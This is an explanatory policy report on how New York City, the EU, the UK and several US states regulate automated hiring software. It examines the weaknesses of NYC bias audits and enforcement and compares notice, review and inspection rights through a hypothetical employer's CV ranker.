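Employers with poor audit results have a financial reason not to publish them. A published audit could help someone sue for discrimination, and losing that case could cost far more than the fine. This makes the published results hard to interpret. The students' search produced 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues. The tools may have treated groups roughly equally, or employers with worse figures may not have published them.

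### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, in the second half of 2023. Most interviewees liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well, and several blamed the words "substantially assist". In public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups had asked the city to remove the phrase because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted it to stay, and the city kept it. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral observers of that dispute.

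Auditors also struggled to get data, because the law binds the employer but the vendor often holds the records. One auditor described the vendor as the only "adversarial" party in the process, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements. The city's guidance on sampling is so sparse that, according to one interviewee, an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave excellent results.

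Some of the demographic data was guessed. One client that had not recorded applicants' sex assumed that half were men and half were women, because that is roughly true of the US population. The rules forbid auditors to infer sex or race from names, but interviewees said it still happened. With only 16 interviews, the study can show that these problems exist but not how many audits they affected.

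### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Sex or race unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
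| No date when the employer first used the tool | 86% of audits |
| No job or type of job identified | 62% of audits |
| Used test data instead of real applicants | 16% of reports |

All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, which divide applicants into many groups, some of them very small. The reports in the students' search had about 30 ratios each. If 4% of the ratios in such a report are below 0.8, it will contain about one low ratio on average, so the 53% is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. Chance alone can produce a low ratio in a small group, so the 53% does not mean that half the tools discriminate.

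Missing data could hide worse results. In several audits, more applicants had an unknown group than a known one. Using the bounds described earlier, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, and 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest.

An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, because each group is compared with the group with the highest rate. Auditors evidently disagreed about which groups could be used for this comparison. The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so many reports included no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

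The law allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. One audit used a random number generator to invent applicants' scores, so it could not show how the tool scores real people. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Comparing results over time was also difficult. The researchers could find 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had replaced the old version with the new one.

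### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025, and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information and complaints line. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the number of calls as 12. If that is right, 75% is only a rough estimate of the failure rate, but the complaints line was clearly unreliable. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told a caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

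The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and how companies posted the results. Some of these might not hold up in a full investigation, but the department was poorly equipped to find them because it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

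Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for enforcing the law. She said the department took an "education-first approach" and had not received a significant number of complaints. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know it is being used.

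Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department attributed this to a shortage of resources, which suggests that it could have looked for violations with more staff.

### What the city has done since

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations nobody has complained about, to research why it receives so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits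 and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

The department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists the department's early priorities as hidden fees, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and the pay of delivery workers. In January the department announced settlements worth more than $5 million with food delivery platforms. One platform agreed to reinstate as many as 10,000 workers whose accounts it had allegedly wrongly deactivated. The department can change how companies treat workers when it makes a law a priority.

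AI has since moved up its agenda. In the autumn Levine set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November the law firm WilmerHale reported in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that DCWP had more money and staff, had a new research and analytics division, and was scrutinising algorithmic decision-making among other practices. The firm advised companies to list their automated employment decision tools. In *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), the New York City Council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

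A larger department could look for employers that should have published an audit but haven't, which its predecessor declined to do. Until it does, null compliance will remain a problem, even if the department carefully reads the audits that employers choose to post.

### How an audit can follow the rules and say little

An auditor may pool data from many employers that use the same tool. Suppose the vendor of Calder's ranker commissions an audit using data from 10,000 applicants, 200 of whom applied to Calder's New York office.

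| Applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder's New York office | 30 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 1,470 of 4,900 | 1,421 of 4,900 | 0.97 |
| All together | 1,500 of 5,000 | 1,439 of 5,000 | 0.96 |

Calder could post the 0.96 ratio on its website, and a reader would have no way to discover the 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to include results from the same analysis. Pooled data could explain the overlap.

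For tools that give scores, the law requires the audit to measure the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 104 men and 96 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.48/0.52 = 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 66 men and 42 women who score at least 40, the ratio is 0.21/0.33 = 0.64. The published audit would report 0.92, although 0.64 is the ratio for who gets an interview.

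Auditors also test each tool separately. Suppose applicants must pass a CV ranker and then a video assessment, and 50% of the men and 42.5% of the women pass each stage. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.85, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But after both stages, 25% of the men and about 18% of the women remain, so the combined ratio is 0.72, which is below the threshold.

Even a thorough audit under this law would leave out age and disability, so it could not have helped Derek Mobley's lawyers show that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants over 40.

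### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. But the employer or vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm with a reputation for harsh reports could lose business. Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had worked with their clients before. Some companies sold help with preparing for an audit, and a few employers had used their own staff, arguing that another department was independent enough.

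Financial auditors face stricter rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. One interviewee defended a closer relationship, saying that clients who received help managing their data gave the auditor better data to examine. That is a good reason for clients to get help, but they could get it from a different firm.

Some auditors report the figures and also state whether a tool "passed". The law sets no pass mark, so each auditor can decide what passing means. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that did so even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

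Vendors can use the audit as advertising. One wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. An HR manager who read that claim might skip the monthly comparison of pass rates, so the audit would make unequal treatment harder to notice.

### The case for the law

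One auditor called the law "the first pancake", which usually comes out badly but makes the later ones better. The comparison has some merit, because before 2023 the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues could find the faults in these audits only because the law made employers publish them. They have put the results and their code online.

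The law also created work for a new trade, bias auditing. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 audit firms, and some of the firms' clients have gone on to buy broader help with managing AI. One interviewee said the audits had led clients to document an AI system and given their staff a vocabulary for discussing it. Such accounts come from people who sell the service, but they are plausible, since even basic documentation would be a step forward for a company that has never recorded applicants' sex.

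The benefits have gone mainly to researchers, auditors and companies that want to improve, and much less to applicants. Applicants who find an audit learn how a tool treated groups of people, perhaps at other companies, and can do little except decide whether to apply.

### Proposed repairs

Groves and colleagues make four broad recommendations, and Gerchick and colleagues make ten more specific ones. The table matches the main proposals to the problems.

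| Problem | Proposed repair | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find or compare the audits | A public register, with old versions kept and a standard format | Both; the format and old versions are from Gerchick and colleagues |
| Employers can exempt themselves | Clearer definitions that favour the people affected | Groves and colleagues |
| Vendors withhold data | Duties for vendors as well as employers; legal rights of access for auditors | Groves and colleagues |
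| Pooled data and medians hide unequal results | Explain where the data came from; report results across the whole range of scores | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Applicants' sex or race is missing | Publish the range of possible impact ratios | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Audits leave out age and disability | Cover more of the groups that discrimination law protects | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Auditors set their own standards | Professional standards and a body to oversee auditors | Groves and colleagues |
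| Employers face little pressure to comply | Register an audit before using a tool; visible penalties for missing audits | Gerchick and colleagues |

Registration would help most, but an employer that thinks the law does not cover its software would not register an audit, and the city would still not know that the software exists. The city could therefore require every large employer that uses software to score, rank or reject applicants to file either an audit or a short statement of why it is exempt. DCWP could then check a random sample of the statements, which would cost far less than investigating every employer and would give the first estimate of how many are breaking the law.

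Setting a pass mark of 0.80 is a more doubtful solution. It would stop employers from publishing a very low ratio and carrying on as before, but it would also give them a stronger reason to pool their data, choose a lenient auditor or leave out groups with low ratios. Some small employers would fail by chance. It would be better to require an employer with a low ratio to investigate the cause, publish its findings and stop using the tool for that job if it cannot justify the difference.

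## What other regulators require and can inspect

New York City's regulator sees little beyond the audits that employers choose to publish. Other regulators can demand documents, collect yearly figures or test the software themselves, but many do so only after a complaint.

| What the regulator can see | Where | Does anyone check without a complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | EU and UK data protection law; the EU AI Act from December 2027 | Authorities may inspect on their own initiative but have to choose their targets |
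| Documents on request | California's civil rights rules | The state may open its own investigation |
| Notices and complaints | Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois | Officials may look, but nothing reaches them routinely |
| Mandatory filings | Illinois video interviews; California privacy rules | Illinois must analyse the figures every year; California may ask for more |

### Employers' duties under the EU AI Act

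The AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. As outlined earlier, an employer that uses such software will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs, monitor it, and suspend its use if there is a risk. The employer must also follow the vendor's instructions. If those instructions limit Calder's CV ranker to office jobs, Calder would break this rule by using it to pick drivers.

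The employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. It must also tell applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them, and a rejected applicant can ask what part the system played.

The national authorities that enforce the Act can demand documents, visit without warning and open an investigation without a complaint. If documents and tests aren't enough, the authorities can ask the vendor for its source code. The maximum fine for an employer that neglects these duties is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

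Vendors must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but private employers don't have to register that they use them. An official could look up Calder's ranker and see who sells it, but not that Calder uses it to reject thousands of people.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July. Under the new text, equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights can ask the AI Act authority for documents about a system, and the authority must get them from the vendor or the employer if necessary. This could bring in expertise on discrimination, which New York City's regulator admitted it lacked.

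### What the delay leaves out

The employers' duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in employment, education and several other fields, according to National Law Review. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected. Applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection, though companies can fairly object to rules whose details nobody has written.

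The amended Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the vendor began selling Calder's ranker in 2024 and never redesigns it, Calder may never owe the new duties for it. Calder may also never owe them for the staff-scoring tool its data team built, if that tool isn't redesigned. Public authorities have to bring their older systems into line by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. The exception also gives vendors a reason to launch products before the December 2027 date and to describe later changes as minor.

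Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended timetable, shows that only part of the EU AI Act has been delayed. The right to an explanation was not delayed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a CV ranker as high-risk don't apply yet. An applicant who relied on this right today would probably have a weak case.

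Two other changes already affect employers. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a weaker duty than the original one to ensure a sufficient level of it. They may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, this permission previously covered only the vendors of high-risk systems. Employers can therefore no longer justify not testing for bias by saying that the Act lets only their vendors use such data.

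### EU data protection law in the meantime

Until December 2027, applicants in the EU depend mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

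The EU's data protection authorities accept in joint guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. Calder could try this argument for its 10,000 graduate applications, but it would be harder to make for the 1,500 driver applications, which one recruiter could read in about 125 hours at five minutes each.

Employers can't avoid the rule simply by having someone approve every score. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. In 2025 the court added that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a copy of the formula is not enough. If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information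 to the authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

An employer must also assess the likely effects on people of a tool like Calder's ranker before using it. The employer keeps the assessment and normally shows it to the regulator only on request. But data protection authorities can order audits, enter premises and access equipment and data, so they can already examine the ranker itself.

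They can do this without a complaint, but they often learn of cases through complaints. In 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 after it refused to tell a customer with a good income and credit record why its software had rejected their credit card application. Someone with a poor record might have accepted the rejection without complaining.

Article 22 of the GDPR concentrates on decisions that software makes alone, so it may not cover a ranked list of candidates if a recruiter really does consider each CV, even if the ranking influences the choice. The AI Act will cover such lists.

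### The UK's rules on automated decisions

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Employers that let software make significant decisions alone may now rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, instead of having to fit one of the three exceptions. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, still face stricter limits.

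In return, the employer must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and arrange for a person to intervene if they ask. These safeguards apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Calder's automatic rejection of a graduate in Manchester can therefore be lawful, but only if the graduate can learn about the automated decision and challenge it.

The argument for the change is that a ban with three narrow exceptions encouraged employers to add a token reviewer, who did little for applicants. The argument against it is that the safeguards now depend on applicants using them, and most won't know whether they have grounds to object.

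The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, can demand information, carry out compulsory audits and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover. It has also audited recruitment tools without waiting for complaints, with the vendors' agreement, and published the results in November 2024. It found that some tools could filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that some guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations. Because these vendors volunteered, the audits can't show what the least careful vendors do.

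Data protection law does not require equal pass rates. A woman in Manchester who suspects that the ranker disadvantages women would need to bring an indirect discrimination claim to an employment tribunal under the Equality Act 2010. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can also investigate employers, but it has to enforce all of British equality law.

### Colorado's change of course

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The law required organisations using AI this way to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. It also required them to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general, who could demand to see the assessments. Officials would not have read the assessments routinely, but every company covered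 would have had to look for unequal outcomes and record what it found.

The Colorado law never took effect. Businesses criticised its broad risk programmes and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court then temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. The attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

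On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the risk programmes and impact assessments. Employers must give notice before they use the software, and the notice can be a prominent link on the application page. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used. They can also correct inaccurate data and request a human review. Vendors and deployers must keep records for three years.

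Colorado's law covers software that "materially influences" a decision, including by ranking or scoring people, as long as its effect is more than trivial. An employer may be exempt from New York City's audit law if it gives the score the same weight as other criteria, but that would not exempt it from Colorado's law.

The bill excludes fraud prevention, routine scheduling, and tools that only summarise or draft material for a person to review. It would probably not cover Calder's misconduct-alert system or strategy chatbot. It would probably cover the staff-scoring tool if the scores affected pay.

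It requires a human reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision, training and enough information about the system. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not defer to the software by default. But the employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If Calder rejected 9,500 Coloradans and all of them asked for a review, it would need about 790 hours at five minutes each and might call that unreasonable. If only 5% asked, it would need about 40 hours and have little reason to refuse.

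Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as under the 2024 version. If a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before the state can act, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This provision expires in 2030. The penalty is up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection law. But the legislature provided only $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of an extra post, or two days a week. At 40 hours per case, one person working those days could handle about 20 cases a year across hiring, housing, lending, insurance and health care.

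Supporters of the new law can argue that an impact assessment may sit unread in a file, whereas a notice reaches the person who lost the job. Recording which system and version scored an applicant would also help with disputes like the one in *Mobley v. Workday*, where the parties disagree about who was scored. The law also gives companies some reason to test for bias, because courts must divide fault between vendor and employer in discrimination cases, and a contract generally can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

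The main argument against the new law is that an employer can send notices that fully comply for years without checking whether its ranking software rejects more women than men. Rejected applicants can't discover this from their own files. The 2024 law would have required such a check. The new law is therefore better suited to finding a job missing from one CV than a bias across thousands of them, which it leaves to people who can afford to sue.

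### Notices and complaints in three other states

Connecticut's governor signed a law on AI in employment on 27 May 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). Since 1 October, an employer accused of discrimination can't use its reliance on automated technology as a defence. The rule is in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which also lets the state's human rights commission or a court consider any testing for bias, including its quality, scope, date and results, and what the employer did about them. This rewards employers that test and then act, but an employer that ignored a low impact ratio could be worse off.

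Employers that deploy such tools in Connecticut from October 2027 must also give applicants a written notice before the decision. The notice must name the tool, explain its purpose and describe the personal data it uses, where that data came from and how the tool will assess it. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules. They don't cover decisions about productivity monitoring or scheduling, so they wouldn't apply to much of what a tool like Calder's staff-scoring system does.

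Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in a way that discriminates against a protected group, even unintentionally, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for such a group. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. People can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and may then sue. The law does not require a bias audit, so an employer may first learn of discrimination from a complaint.

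California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems and treat an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, as relevant evidence. Employers must keep the systems' data for four years, so the records should still exist when the state's Civil Rights Department investigates, which it can do on its own initiative.

Governor Gavin Newsom also signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies from 1 July 2027 and covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employee must get written notice and can ask for a description of the data behind the result.

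The check may be weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If a faulty scanner made a warehouse worker look slow, rereading the scanner's records would seem to confirm the score. Calder would do better to ask the worker's supervisor, which the law allows but doesn't require.

SB 947 is narrower than its predecessors. Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that would also have required notice before an employer used an automated system, HR Dive reported. Earlier drafts of SB 947 would have let workers sue for damages and get a copy of the past 12 months of their data, according to the versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a penalty of $500 per violation. But once the enforcers show that an employer used an automated system to discipline someone, the employer has to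 prove that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the system.

### Figures and assessments that employers must file

Mandatory filings give regulators information even when nobody complains. Since 2022, Illinois has required an annual report from employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to interview in person. The report must give the race and ethnicity of the applicants they advanced, rejected and hired. The state's commerce department must analyse the figures and tell the governor and legislature whether they suggest racial bias.

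This comes closer to routine checking than anything in Colorado's law, but it is easy to avoid. An employer that has a recruiter glance at each result can claim it doesn't rely solely on AI. Software that ranks CVs is exempt however much the employer relies on it, because it doesn't analyse videos.

California's privacy rules go further. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in hiring must tell applicants beforehand and explain its logic on request. They must also let applicants opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a person or meet another exception. Businesses must assess the risks too, by 31 December 2027 for uses that began before 2026.

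By April 2028 these businesses must tell the California Privacy Protection Agency how many assessments they have done for each kind of processing, including automated decisions about people. The agency can then ask for the full assessments. It will have a rough list of companies that use software to make these decisions, which no authority in Colorado or New York City has. But the list will omit companies that decide the rules don't apply to them because their recruiters are sufficiently involved, and it won't include impact ratios.

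### The federal retreat

The US Labor Department used to review federal contractors' hiring for unequal outcomes by race and sex without waiting for applicants to complain. It did so under a 1965 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A member of the EEOC, which enforces workplace discrimination law, can still file a charge to open a case when no applicant has complained. This power is particularly useful for checking hiring software, because rejected applicants rarely know how the software treated everyone else.

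On 23 April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September the EEOC told its offices to close their remaining disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. People whose charges it closed could still sue, but without help from the agency's investigators.

The retreat went further in June 2026, when the Justice Department issued an opinion against the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, although that opinion does not bind the courts. The EEOC can still pursue employers that discriminate intentionally, but it is now unlikely to investigate most of the problems that testing finds in a CV ranker, such as a parser that misses part-time jobs, because they are unintentional.

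State regulators therefore matter more, although the administration opposes many of their laws too. Lowenstein Sandler says an executive order challenging state AI laws has complicated the position in Colorado. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may make a small enforcement office more cautious.

### One CV in Denver, New York and Berlin

Suppose Calder advertises a sales job in each of these cities in January 2027, and the same woman applies for each one. Her CV would score 50 if it were read correctly, but the parser misses three years of part-time work and the ranker gives her 35. Calder's software rejects her overnight, and what she learns depends on the city.

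| | Denver | New York | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Calder must tell her that it uses the ranker and how to find out more | Calder must tell her at least ten business days ahead that it uses the ranker and what it assesses | Calder must tell her that software makes the decision, broadly how, and with what consequences |
| After the rejection | Within 30 days, an explanation of the ranker's role and her rights | No explanation of the ranker's role | An explanation if she asks |
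| Human review | If commercially reasonable | No right to one under the audit law | Yes, if Calder can justify letting software decide at all |
| Main regulator that could inspect | Colorado's attorney general | The city's consumer and worker protection department | Berlin's data protection authority, perhaps with its Dutch counterpart |

In Denver and Berlin the applicant can ask for her data, notice the missing jobs and have the record corrected. Colorado's law does not require Calder to change the score, but a proper reviewer would have to read her original CV. In New York she may never find out about the error unless she sues. She can look up Calder's published audit there, but it will describe groups of applicants, not what happened to her own CV.

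None of the three regulators will automatically hear about the rejection. Berlin's authority has the strongest powers because it can inspect the records and equipment behind the score. New York's department can notice if a published audit is missing or out of date. Colorado's attorney general can demand Calder's records, but must first suspect wrongdoing. If the rejected applicant believes the ranker disadvantages women, she can also take a discrimination complaint to the state or city human rights agency in Denver or New York, or go to a labour court in Berlin. The EEOC is unlikely to pursue the case for her.

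The AI Act doesn't help her in Berlin, because its duties for employers don't start for another 11 months and may never cover this version of the ranker.

Calder could turn off automatic rejection and have a recruiter read every CV with the score beside it. In New York, it could then decide that the audit law no longer applies if the score counts no more than any other factor. In Berlin, Article 22 would no longer apply if the recruiter really considered each applicant. In Denver, Calder would still have to give the applicant the notice, the explanation and the chance of a review if the score had affected the outcome.
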